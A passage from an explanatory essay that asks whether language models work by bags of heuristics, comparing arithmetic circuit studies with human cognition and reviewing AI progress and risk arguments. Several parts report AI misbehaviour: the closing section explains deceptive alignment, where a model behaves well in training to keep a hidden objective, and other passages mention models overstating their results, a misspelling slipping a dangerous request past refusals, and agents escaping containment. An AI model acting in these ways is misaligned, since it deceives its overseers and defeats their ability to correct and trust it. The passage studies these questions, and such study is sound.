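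The pattern of errors is better evidence for the hypothesis than the match between predicted and measured accuracy. Baeumel and colleagues calculated that a model with this heuristic should get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, and the measured scores ranged from 94.6% to 98.0%. But the calculation treats all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely. A sum of 9 is the most common and comes up about one time in ten, so a model that guesses in those cases should be right about 95% of the time. Three of the four scores were higher than that, which suggests that the models use at least some information from the last column. Baeumel and colleagues also didn't test whether larger models take more columns into account.

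### "Just" a bag of heuristics

Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, criticise people who deny that language models think because the models are "just" something simple. They call this "Justaism", after a label the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had used. One version holds that a model is just a next-token predictor. They reply that by the same logic evolution made humans "just next-child producers", so a simple goal can produce a complicated system. Another version holds that a model is just a machine. They answer that if this means only humans can think by definition, the definition is too restrictive to be useful, and that biologists made progress by dropping similar restrictions for animals.

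They also sketch a third version, in which a model merely reproduces patterns from its training data. They object that people who argue this way often don't show how much a model relies on memory, or explain why relying on memory would rule out thinking. The second objection also applies to "just a bag of heuristics", because the phrase describes the parts without explaining what a system made of such parts can't do.

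Queloz and Beckmann describe a closely related mistake, which they call the "heuristic exclusion fallacy". People make it when they find that a model uses a crude rule and conclude that its answer can't come from a sound mechanism. Their example is Claude's addition of 36 and 59, in which two imprecise paths combine to give the exact answer. They propose judging the whole combination by its reliability over a stated range of cases, which makes soundness a matter of degree. They also point out that "pattern-matching" describes good medical diagnoses as well as bad ones, so the phrase can't help a doctor decide which to trust.

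The skeptic has a good answer, because Hussain and colleagues explicitly exempt research that identifies particular deficits, and the one-digit lookahead is one. Researchers have named the ability that the models lack, offered an explanation, and listed sums that the models should get wrong and often do. The skeptic can add that the parallel adder shows only that local rules can amount to an algorithm. Nobody has found a short description that generates the rules in Llama 3 8B, so calling them an algorithm is also unsupported. But this answer limits the skeptic's claim to specific errors in specific models, and it won't apply to a newer model that reliably gets sums like 147 + 255 right.

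## Are human minds built from heuristics too?

The fourth step of the skeptics' argument is that human minds work differently, using general models of the world. People are the standard example of general intelligence. If they also rely on narrow rules, finding such rules in a machine can't by itself show that its competence is shallow.

Psychologists have studied how people do arithmetic, play board games and find their way, the same kinds of tasks that AI researchers chose for their networks. But psychologists can rarely switch off a person's neurons to see what changes, so most of their evidence comes from people's answers, response times and descriptions of their own methods. This evidence is more like that from the Manhattan study than the evidence about heuristic neurons.

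### How children add

A child who can't remember what 3 + 6 makes might count from 1 all the way to 9. A quicter method, the *min strategy*, starts at the larger number and counts on: 6, 7, 8, 9. For about 15 years, most psychologists thought that first and second graders always added this way. If so, the time a child takes should depend only on the smaller number,

$$t = t_0 + k\,\min(a, b),$$

where $k$ is the time for one count. Children's average times fitted this line in both Europe and North America.

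The theory was still wrong, as Siegler (1988) explains in *Transitions in Strategy Choices*. When he also asked children how they had solved each problem, they described five strategies, and most children used at least three. They reported the min strategy on only 36% of the problems. Their times supported what they said. The formula explained 86% of the variation in times on problems where a child reported the min strategy, but less than 40% for each of the other strategies. The children had seemed to use a single algorithm because their times were averaged across several strategies.

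Siegler built a computer simulation of how children choose strategies for arithmetic problems. It links each problem to several possible answers, some of them wrong, and the links vary in strength. For 2 + 1, the link to 3 has 80% of the total strength, while for 3 + 5 the strength is spread over several numbers. The simulation picks a strategy at random, favouring those that have been fast and accurate before. If the strategy is to recall the answer from memory, it draws an answer with probability proportional to the strength of its link, and gives that answer only if the link is strong enough. Otherwise it picks a strategy again. No supervising process chooses the strategy, yet the simulation makes many of the same choices and mistakes as children.

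The weighted links resemble a bag of heuristics, but some of the strategies they compete with are general algorithms, such as counting, which works for any two whole numbers given enough time. The children Siegler studied switched between the two kinds of method from one problem to the next.

### From an algorithm to a lookup table

With practice, children rely less on algorithms. *Executive Functions and Strategic Aspects of Arithmetic Performance* (Lemaire, 2010) describes a study in which Lemaire and Siegler tested French second graders three times in one school year as they learned to multiply. The table compares the first test with the last.

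| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Remembered the answer | 38% | 92% |
| Added repeatedly (4 + 4 + 4 for 3 × 4) | 30% | 6% |
| Said "I don't know" | 32% | 2% |
| Average time | 9.9 seconds | 3.3 seconds |

The children replaced repeated addition, a general algorithm, with something close to a lookup table. The small networks that learned modular addition did the opposite, moving from memorised answers to a general method. Adults, like the children, replace procedures with memorised answers. In *Bending the Power Law*, Rickard (1997) gave adults an invented kind of arithmetic with a step-by-step procedure. By about the 60th time they saw a problem, they had switched entirely to remembering its answer, and what they had learned was highly specific to the problems they had practised.

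Adults are better at 3 × 4 than at 7 × 8, partly because the smaller product is easier to recall. Their memory for arithmetic also shows signs of competing associations. Zbrodoff and Logan (2000) describe an experiment in which people took longer to reject 3 + 4 = 12 than 3 + 4 = 11. Twelve is the answer to 3 × 4, and that association apparently interfered even though the problem was addition.

People use shortcuts too. An even number times any whole number is even, so 4 × 38 can't be 153. Lemaire and a colleague asked people to judge whether equations such as 4 × 38 = 153 were true. When most of the false equations broke the odd-even rule, people rejected the rule-breaking ones in about 2.4 seconds on average, compared with 2.7 seconds for false equations that obeyed it, such as 4 × 38 = 154. The odd-even check is a heuristic in this report's sense because wrong answers like 154 pass it.

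But people don't seem to add up such rules in the way that Llama 3 8B adds up the pushes from its neurons. Masse and Lemaire, in *Do people combine the parity- and five-rule checking strategies in product verification?*, used a second rule, that a multiple of 5 must end in 0 or 5. The false answer 15 × 4 = 62 breaks only this rule, while 15 × 4 = 61 would break both. If the rules' effects added up, people should reject the second kind faster. They were equally fast and accurate on both, so Masse and Lemaire concluded that people use the single most efficient rule. (People might still run both checks at once and respond to whichever finishes first, if the rule about fives always wins.)

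### Faulty procedures and odd numbers

Some human mistakes come from an algorithm with a wrong step. In the 1970s, John Seely Brown and Richard Burton catalogued schoolchildren's subtraction errors and found that many pupils followed a faulty rule quite consistently. A common one is to subtract the smaller digit from the larger in every column, even when the smaller digit is on top. For 226 − 68, this gives 242 instead of 158. The rule is still a general procedure, since it can be stated briefly, applies to numbers of any length, and gives the right answer whenever no borrowing is needed.

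People can also know the right procedure and still get the wrong answer. In *The difficulties of executing simple algorithms* (2013), the cognitive scientist Gary Lupyan reports that some educated adults classified 798 as odd, even when they could state the rule for even numbers and had no time limit. A sizeable minority also thought 400 was "more even" than 798. Lupyan argues that people never fully separate a rule from the details of the case, so the two odd digits in 798 can mislead them. He thinks this sensitivity to detail makes people flexible but bad at calculations where context shouldn't matter.

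Lupyan told Barncard (2013), in *Even or odd*, that people follow rules, though imperfectly, and yet can build computers that follow them perfectly. He considers it a big question where that ability comes from.

### Chess masters and scrambled boards

In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. A master correctly placed around 16 of the roughly two dozen pieces in positions from real games, and a beginner placed about four. When the pieces were scattered at random, the master did no better than the beginner, though later studies found that masters keep a small advantage. Chase and Simon concluded that masters recognise familiar groups of pieces, and Simon estimated that a master knows tens of thousands of these groups.

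A chess master's large store of specific patterns, built up over years and of little use on unfamiliar boards, resembles what skeptics describe in AI. But it is only part of a master's skill. The test measured memory rather than play, and strong players also calculate several moves ahead. A master could still work out every legal move on a scrambled board, because the rules of chess apply whether or not the position looks familiar.

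### A maze with wormholes

If people navigate by a mental map with consistent distances and directions, they should struggle in a place that no such map can represent. Warren, Rothman and colleagues (2017) built such a place in *Wormholes in virtual space*. Participants wearing virtual-reality headsets walked through a hedge maze that was 11 metres across and contained eight objects. Two invisible "wormholes" moved a walker 6 or 10 metres across the maze and turned the scene by 90°. The views on either side matched, so the jump was seamless. Other participants learned the same maze without wormholes.

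The researchers compared three kinds of knowledge. A *Euclidean map* gives every place a position in one coordinate system. A *topological graph* records only which places are connected. A *labelled graph* adds rough lengths and angles to the connections, which may not be consistent with each other.

Participants learned the impossible wormhole maze about as quickly as the ordinary one, and used the wormhole route on 84% of the trips where it was shorter. The researchers then made the hedges vanish and asked participants to walk straight from one object to another. In the ordinary maze, people were off by an average of 4°. In the wormhole maze, they were off by 37° towards where the wormhole made the object seem to be. Complete reliance on the wormhole would have produced an error of 45°.

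Their answers were also inconsistent. On any map, the direction from the cactus to the bookcase is the opposite of the direction back. In the wormhole maze, people's two directions were an average of 75° away from being opposite, compared with 9° in the ordinary maze. In a second experiment, people reversed the order of neighbouring objects in 66% of cases. No one in the first experiment noticed anything odd about the space, and only one of 11 people did in the second. Warren and colleagues concluded that people use a labelled graph.

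Baumann and Mallot (2023) dispute that in *Metric information in cognitive maps*, which reanalysed the same data. They placed the maze's corners on a flat map and shifted them until the distances and turns matched a walker's experience as closely as possible. No flat map can match every distance and turn, but this distorted one predicted people's shortcuts as well as the labelled graph did. The contradictions arise only in comparison with the real room, which people's maps may not match.

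In another experiment, people seem to have imposed consistency on an inconsistent space. McAvan and McNamara (2026), in *Mental Representations of Impossible Non-Euclidean Environments*, used two virtual rooms that overlapped by a metre, so their combined length was too great for the space around them. Participants later drew two nearly square rooms side by side, which would have fitted. Nobody mentioned the overlap, and when people pointed between objects whose order the overlap had reversed, they were off by about 82°. McAvan and McNamara interpret this as evidence that people had formed a coherent but inaccurate map. Peer, Brunec and colleagues, in *Structuring Knowledge with Cognitive Maps and Cognitive Graphs*, suggest that one person may have both maps and graphs and use whichever suits the situation.

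These results make the impossible streets in the Manhattan study look less damning, since someone who drew a map from Warren's participants' shortcuts might also have to invent some strange corridors. But there is an important difference. Warren's participants learned from an impossible maze, whereas the Manhattan networks learned from routes through a real city and still produced an incoherent map. In the ordinary maze, people's directions varied a lot from one attempt to the next but were nearly right on average. The experiment therefore shows that people tolerate inconsistency, not that they would invent it to the same extent. (Some evidence from real places does point that way. Warren and colleagues cite studies in which people gave different distances for the same trip in opposite directions.)

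### Remainders and tricks in the brain

Recordings from animals offer a rare look at the components behind such behaviour. A *grid cell* in a rat's brain is active whenever the rat is at one of many regularly spaced points on the floor. Baumann and Mallot note that researchers believe these cells help track distance and direction as an animal moves. The animal can't determine its location from a single grid cell, because the cell responds the same way at all of its points.

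Ila Fiete and colleagues proposed in 2008 that the brain combines these cells as a code of remainders. Cells with the same spacing show how far the rat is past the nearest point of their grid, like the remainder after dividing by the spacing. Along a corridor, spacings of 7, 11 and 13 units would together identify 1,001 different positions. The same arithmetic would let 31 neurons pick out any answer from 0 to 1,000. Real cells are noisy and the rat moves in two dimensions, so the brain's version can't be this exact. Still, a cell that looks crude on its own could be part of a precise and very general system, like a single rule in the parallel adder.

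Perception may be less orderly. The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran argued in the 1980s that vision is a "bag of tricks", a collection of shortcuts that evolution kept because they worked well enough. One shortcut is to assume that light comes from above. A flat disc shaded lighter at the top therefore looks like a bump, and the same disc turned upside down looks like a hollow. The assumption is usually right outdoors, and people can't turn it off even when they know the picture is flat.

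### When a simple rule wins

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer goes further and argues that heuristics can be better than more thorough methods. His best-known example, *take-the-best*, can be used to judge which of two cities is larger. It checks clues, such as whether a city is the national capital or has a major football team, in order of reliability and stops at the first one that separates the two cities, ignoring the rest.

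In 1999, Gigerenzer and colleagues tested this rule on 20 sets of real data against multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the clues together. Regression did better on the cases used to set up the two methods, with 77% right against 75%. On new cases, take-the-best did better, with 71% against 68%. The usual explanation divides a method's expected error into three parts:

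$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}.$$

Bias is error from a method's built-in simplifications, and variance is error from its sensitivity to the particular examples it learned from. Take-the-best has more bias than regression, but regression has to estimate many weights, so with few examples it partly fits chance patterns in the data. Its higher variance can then add more error than its lower bias removes.

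This counts against any general rule that heuristics fail on new cases, although the new cases came from the same data sets, so the conditions hadn't really changed. But it is a poor defence of language models, because their heuristics have little in common with take-the-best. Take-the-best succeeds because it uses very little information, whereas a model like Llama 3 8B adds up thousands of rules learned from an enormous amount of text.

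Gary Marcus describes the whole human mind as untidy in his 2008 book *Kluge*, whose title is an engineers' word for a clumsy solution that works surprisingly well. According to *Gary Marcus's Kluge and the benchmark of perfection*, a critical review, Marcus argues that evolution could only make small changes to what already existed, which left people with unreliable memories and poor judgement. The reviewer objects that Marcus is too quick to treat errors as proof of bad design. Some errors may result from trade-offs that make another ability possible, or from habits that served people well in a different environment.

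Marcus's two positions are compatible because a clumsy mind can still contain a stable model of the world, which he thinks language models lack. But anyone who accepts *Kluge*'s account of the human mind can't consistently argue that a system must be incapable because its workings are a patchwork.

### What people can do with a procedure

People differ from the networks in earlier sections most clearly in how they acquire and use explicit procedures. Siegler and Eric Jenkins gave seven addition problems a day, for about 30 sessions, to four- and five-year-olds who showed no sign of knowing the min strategy. Seven of the nine children invented it, after roughly 210 problems at most and in some cases only a few dozen. Problems such as 24 + 3, which are tedious to count from 1, helped a great deal. Within two sessions of their introduction, children's use of the min strategy rose from 15% to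 65% of the problems they solved by counting, and they kept using it when ordinary problems returned.

Deng and colleagues, by contrast, gave language models thousands of multiplication problems without getting them past guesswork on the middle digits. The comparison is uneven, since multiplication is harder and the children could already count. But nothing in the arithmetic studies resembles a child who meets an awkward problem, finds a better method and then applies it elsewhere. (The children's insight into their own methods was less impressive. Some said that they had counted from 1 when they had audibly started from the larger number, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying a 1 that the researchers could not find.)

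People can also learn a method from a teacher and apply it far beyond the examples. A ten-year-old who has learned long multiplication with three-digit numbers can, with enough patience, multiply twelve-digit numbers. This takes 144 single-digit products plus the additions, so the child will need to check for slips. But the method doesn't stop working beyond a certain length, as a bag of heuristics usually would.

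The third advantage is finding a new route when the old one is blocked. Chrastil and Warren (2014), in *From Cognitive Maps to Cognitive Graphs*, let people explore a virtual maze freely and then sent them to particular places. People most often chose routes and detours they had not walked while learning, and they typically took the shortest. A labelled graph is enough to do this without a perfect map. Nobody learns to navigate from efficient routes alone, so the fairest comparison is with the Manhattan network trained on random walks, which also coped well with detours.

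### Do human limits lead to abstraction?

In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Melanie Mitchell speculates that constraints on human thinking may explain why people rely on abstraction more than language models do, even if people use heuristics too. People have little working memory, think slowly, run on limited energy and live in changing surroundings, so they can't learn an enormous number of specific rules and have to find general ones. She suggests that machines might need similar constraints to generalise as well as people do.

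An experiment from 1993 seems to support her. According to the review of *Kluge*, the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman found that a network with a long memory failed to learn basic grammar from sentences. When he limited its memory to a few words, it learned simple rules, and as he relaxed the limit, it learned more than the unrestricted network had. But Douglas Rohde and David Plaut reported in 1999 that similar networks gained nothing from starting with such limits. The small networks that learned modular addition offer better support, because a penalty on large weights during training helped to remove the memorised answers and leave the general method.

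Evidence from children is less favourable to Mitchell's argument. *The Evolution of Finger Counting Strategies in Addition* cites a study of six-year-olds in which those with more working memory were more likely to use the more advanced method of counting on from one of the numbers. Children with less working memory tended to show both numbers on their fingers and count them all. So a smaller memory doesn't seem to push children towards the more advanced method. That doesn't refute Mitchell, because even the children with the best memories have far less capacity than a language model.

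The adults in Rickard's study had a general procedure but abandoned it once the same problems had come up often enough. This suggests that her point about changing surroundings may matter as much as the one about memory, since people readily memorise answers when problems repeat.

One of Mitchell's readers replied with a comparison to flight. Birds use energy far more efficiently than aeroplanes, but aeroplanes have so much power that their inefficiency doesn't matter. If the comparison holds, a machine could still achieve a lot with methods less efficient than a human's.

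### Mental arithmetic, paper and calculators

Much of the contrast between people and models depends on which conditions are compared. A fair comparison would give both the same aids:

| Task | Person | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | mental arithmetic | the answer as the next token |
| Use written steps | pen and paper | intermediate steps in text |
| Hand over the calculation | calculator or program | running code |

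Nikankin and colleagues studied the case in the first row, so their heuristic neurons are best compared with what happens when someone sees 7 × 8 and thinks of 56. A person doing long division on paper belongs in a different row. Without paper, few people could multiply two twelve-digit numbers.

A set of heuristics can achieve more when the steps are written down. A person who multiplies on paper still recalls each small product from memory, where it competes with other associations. The algorithm is in the order of the steps and the paper that stores the results. A reasoning model could combine reliable small steps in the same way, even if heuristics produced every step.

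In 2025, models often followed written procedures less faithfully than a person would. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, failed on large Tower of Hanoi puzzles even with a correct algorithm in its prompt. A model can avoid this problem by writing a program and running it, because the computer carries out every step exactly. Allowing this is fair when testing what the whole system can do, but the results reveal little about how the model calculates by itself.

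### Symbols and neural networks

In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025), Griffiths, Lake and colleagues call such matched tests "species-fair". They discuss an older form of the claim that minds and networks differ. In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that thought must work by rules that operate on symbols. Anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" also understands "cats chase dogs", but the neural networks of the time were not guaranteed to do the same.

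Griffiths and colleagues reply that neural networks now show most of the behaviour that was supposed to require symbols. Even in GPT-2's output, about 67% of sentences had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data shared. Networks often fail on inputs longer than those they trained on, but people also lose track of sentences with several nested clauses, which psychologists attribute to limited memory rather than a lack of grammatical knowledge.

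People are also less systematic than the symbolic theory implies. Both people and language models judge an argument's logic less accurately when its conclusion conflicts with what they know about the world. In some experiments where people had to work out and combine new rules, neural networks trained on many small learning problems matched their answers best. Models that followed the rules perfectly matched less well because people did not always follow them.

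Griffiths and colleagues conclude from this that the traditional evidence no longer shows that people think by manipulating symbols. They suggest that logic and grammar describe the problems people solve, while something more like a neural network describes how people solve them. This view undercuts a sharp division between humans who follow rules and machines that use heuristics. But it doesn't establish that brains and language models use the same methods, since two systems can behave alike for different reasons. A network might also contain a symbolic system in some form, which is one reason Griffiths and colleagues call for more work on what happens inside networks.

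They acknowledge that language models still differ from people. A misspelling or a change of tone can lead a model to answer a dangerous request that it would otherwise refuse. The models also learn from trillions of words, whereas researchers estimate that a person needs between 10 million and 100 million. Networks trained on that little text use language much worse. The successful models also learned from material that people had already organised with symbols, including computer code and mathematics. Children get some of this material at school, but researchers have yet to build a network that develops strong symbolic abilities from the kind of experience a young child has.

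## Do the findings limit what AI can do or how dangerous it can be?

The skeptics conclude that AI capabilities will stall and that people can discount the risk of a catastrophe. The claim about stalling is a forecast, so later results can test it. The claim about risk combines several inferences, some of which don't depend on how a model computes.

### Results since April 2025

When Mims suggested in April 2025 that performance "might be plateauing", the evaluation group METR had just introduced a way to measure progress. METR gives AI agents a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. One way to write the curve is

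$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs and $\beta$ sets how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. When $t = h$ the probability is one half, so $h$ is the model's 50% *time horizon*. It measures how hard a task the model can manage, not how long the model works on it.

The best public models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. By then, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The hour and the week are only roughly comparable because METR had added much longer tasks since 2025.

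The trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis, accounting for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although a systematic error in the human times could change a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking humans 30 minutes are hardly any harder for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. Progress since March 2025 has been at horizons above 30 minutes, where longer tasks are harder for AI.

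The second measure is ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the coloured-grid puzzles that Beger and colleagues used. In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that OpenAI's o3 scored 3%. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

The most striking examples are in mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on a standard approximation method is NP-hard, so almost certainly no efficient program can do it. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, has certified the proof. In November, Anthropic's models proved the generalised Riemann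 hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed, in 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a central conjecture about which quantities a small number of additions and multiplications can compute. Aaronson (2026) notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the two proofs give different numerical bounds.

One of the 372 results is a method for multiplying two $n$-digit numbers in slightly fewer than $n \log n$ steps, which Aaronson says breaks a barrier that had stood since the 1960s. The saving is far too small to matter in practice, but AI has produced a new general algorithm for the same task on which researchers had found smaller models guessing the middle digits.

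### Why high scores don't reveal the mechanism

These results rule out a low ceiling on what AI can do. The skeptics' forecast depended on two premises, that models are bags of heuristics and that bags of heuristics can't get very far. The results show that at least one premise is wrong, but not which one, so the models that produced them may still use heuristics. A skeptic can still believe that frontier models work by combining narrow rules, as long as they accept that narrow rules can lead to a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture.

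The proof contains hints both for and against the argument. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked for years towards proving the conjecture, read the paper on the night of its release and sent her first impressions to Aaronson, her husband. She said it "invents a completely new bizarre code", a way of representing information that is neither of the two codes she would have expected. That makes it hard to believe that the model simply retrieved the proof. She also found the paper almost unreadable, with irrelevant citations and many mentions of earlier work that didn't explain why it applied. A system that stitches together familiar-looking pieces might write this way, but so might a human mathematician, and a paper's style is weak evidence about how its author thinks.

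Researchers would have to look inside the models to settle the question, and the companies keep those models' weights private.

### How written steps add computation

The circuit studies mostly examined models that answer without writing out intermediate steps. Writing out those steps removes some of the limits those studies found, much as working on paper does for a person.

The smaller models that Baeumel and colleagues tested had trouble with the first digit of sums such as 147 + 255, because it depends on a carry that starts at the last digits. A model could instead write the sum from right to left. It would add 7 and 5, write 2 and note a carry of 1. It would then add 4, 5 and 1, write 0 and note another carry. Finally, it would add 1, 2 and 1 and write 4, which gives 402. Each step needs only two digits and a carry, so a lookup table with 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 entries, used repeatedly,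 can add numbers of any length.

Written steps also allow longer chains of reasoning. A network with $L$ layers can carry out at most $L$ layers of computation in sequence before it produces a token. That token then goes back in at the first layer, so after $T$ tokens the longest possible chain is

$$L \times T.$$

Llama 3 8B has 32 layers. With 1,000 written tokens, a calculation could pass through up to 32,000 layers in sequence.

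Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) tested an extreme case of this idea in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*. They used a Lag system, a very simple kind of computer that works on a string of symbols. At each step it reads the first two symbols, looks up the rule for that pair, adds one or two symbols to the end of the string and deletes the first. One set of 1,857 such rules is *universal*, meaning it can carry out any algorithm if the string can grow without limit. The researchers used an automated search to find a prompt that made a Llama 4 model apply all 1,857 rules correctly. Because they always took the model's most probable output, it would give the same correct answer each time a rule came up.

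A model whose single steps amount to a lookup table can, in principle, run any program. This defeats the argument that a system made of narrow rules can never carry out a general procedure. It is much weaker evidence about what models do in practice, because the set-up needs a special prompt and an outside program that moves the model along the string. Lewandowski and colleagues got the same result from untrained networks with random weights, after training separate networks to translate the symbols, so the ability to run any program can't be what makes a model competent. The researchers conclude that training makes models easier to program rather than more powerful in principle.

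Tools help in a different way. Besides running a model's programs exactly, a computer can check its answers, which can make up for a model that is usually wrong. If each attempt has a probability $q$ of being right and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right is

$$1 - (1 - q)^k.$$

A model that finds a valid proof only once in 100 tries has a 99.3% chance of finding one in 500. If a proof checker such as Lean can pick out a valid one, the model is nearly as good as a reliable mathematician. Without a checker, the user has 500 proofs, about five of them valid, and no easy way to tell which.

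### Kambhampati's explanation

Subbarao Kambhampati's explanation of reasoning models relies heavily on such checks. He told Quanta Magazine that these models are language models with more specific training and "no extra magic". His hypothesis of approximate retrieval is that a model draws on the many worked examples in its training data and assembles steps that resemble them. Training works especially well in mathematics and programming because a computer can check whether a proof is valid or a program runs, and reward the model when it succeeds. Many AI products also add ordinary software that guides the model and verifies its output.

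This explanation fits where the progress has been. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that AI capabilities had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warned that progress might not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Checking also still seems to matter for the reliability of the results. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, observed that nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, but several without one had turned out to be wrong.

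Kambhampati also doubts that the written steps are a record of reasoning. He compares them to mumbling to oneself to jog one's memory. In 2025 his laboratory replaced a model's correct steps with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. Researchers at New York University had found in 2024 that a string of dots could sometimes replace written reasoning. A team from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, found that 30% to 60% of the steps in some leading open models had very little effect on the answers.

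These experiments are good evidence that the text can mislead a reader about how the model reached its answer, but weaker evidence that no reasoning takes place. Each dot gives the network an extra position at which to compute, so the dots may help by allowing more calculations in parallel. They can't allow a longer sequence of dependent calculations, because a fixed string of dots carries no result back to the first layer. A long procedure such as adding from right to left needs tokens that record intermediate results. The other 40% to 70% of the steps may include such tokens.

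Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI rejects this picture. When Quanta's reporter asked whether a tool such as Lean had helped with the May 2026 proof about unit distances, he replied that the model reasons as a human would, and that humans don't use Lean when they reason. He also said that anyone could read the model's reasoning, but OpenAI had released only a rewritten summary, which two human experts had produced with the help of another OpenAI model. If no checker was involved, verification during the run can't explain that proof. Kambhampati can still point to checkable answers in training, and outsiders don't have the information to decide between the two accounts.

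### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Bubeck's more practical reply is that discussing what models can do is more productive than arguing that they do it for the wrong reasons. Melanie Mitchell partly agrees. Her example was AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein shapes, which is useful even though nobody knows what statistical patterns it relies on. But she said that people want "the right answer for the right reason" so that they can trust a system on other problems.

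A model's reliance on heuristics matters less when someone can check its answer. A theorem that Lean has verified is true no matter how the model found it, because the proof itself justifies the theorem. Medical advice or a choice of research project can't be verified this way, so the user has to rely on the model's past record. That record is a good guide to the next case only if whatever made the model right before still applies. A network that identifies skin cancer partly by the rulers in the photographs could have an excellent record and then fail at a clinic that includes a ruler in every photograph.

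### Where models are still weak

Recent results on tasks without checkable answers are less impressive. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, then had its own staff score the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There are signs of improvement here too. Faisal reports that METR rated one model's work on the design task "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model was clearly below it.

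Ordinary work inside companies also differs from METR's tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Faisal reports that the company figures were only about 16 and 9 minutes. Part of the gap arises because METR's tasks are self-contained and its human times come from people new to the project, who may need hours for something an experienced employee does quickly. Still, a gap that large suggests that horizons on clean tasks greatly overstate what models can do unaided on messy ones.

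Research is another weak spot. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) describes a test in which two models spent thousands of dollars on experiments, trying to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task, and they had already been exposed to the human method.

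AI may still be speeding up AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The estimate is very uncertain (METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. If the estimate is roughly right, models can help a great deal with research before they can invent good methods by themselves, since much of the work is programming and running experiments.

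None of these weaknesses shows that the models rely on heuristics. A system with excellent general algorithms for programming could still be poor at judging philosophy if its training had rewarded only programming.

### Three inferences about risk

A reader who concludes that AI can't be very dangerous might be relying on any of three inferences, which need different evidence:

| Inference | What it depends on |
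|---|---|
| AI systems are too weak to cause a catastrophe | capability |
| AI systems run on heuristics, so they have no stable goals of their own | mechanism |
| AI systems run on heuristics, so their failures are hard to predict | mechanism; capability affects how much harm follows |

Only the first two are reasons for reassurance.

The claim that AI is too weak to be dangerous needs evidence about what AI can do. A cyberattack is just as harmful if the system carrying it out relies on thousands of overlapping rules. Findings about heuristics could support the claim only by showing that such systems can't become very capable, and the results since 2025 have removed that support. One could still argue that models lack particular abilities that a catastrophe would require, such as good judgement over a long and messy project, but that argument would rest on tests like METR's and would have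 to be revised whenever the models improved. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago even his most skeptical colleagues would have agreed to start worrying once AI solved major mathematical problems and agents broke out of containment. He objects to people who now respond to each such event by naming a new condition for worrying.

### Would a bag of heuristics have goals?

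The mechanism does matter to the argument about goals, whose best-known source is *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues. They define an *optimiser* as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Training is itself an optimiser, since it searches for network weights that score well. They worried that training might produce a network that is also an optimiser, with an objective different from the one its developers intended.

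In an unfamiliar situation, such a network could still search effectively, but for the wrong thing. Hubinger and colleagues worried most about *deceptive alignment*, in which the network has an objective that extends beyond its training and understands that training could change that objective. It therefore behaves well during training in order to keep its objective and pursue it later.

A pure bag of heuristics has no represented objective and no search, so it could not be deceptive in this way. When its rules stopped fitting the situation, we would expect it to make mistakes rather than scheme. If someone showed that frontier models were pure bags of heuristics, we would have good reason to worry less about this particular danger. But several obstacles keep us from drawing that conclusion now.

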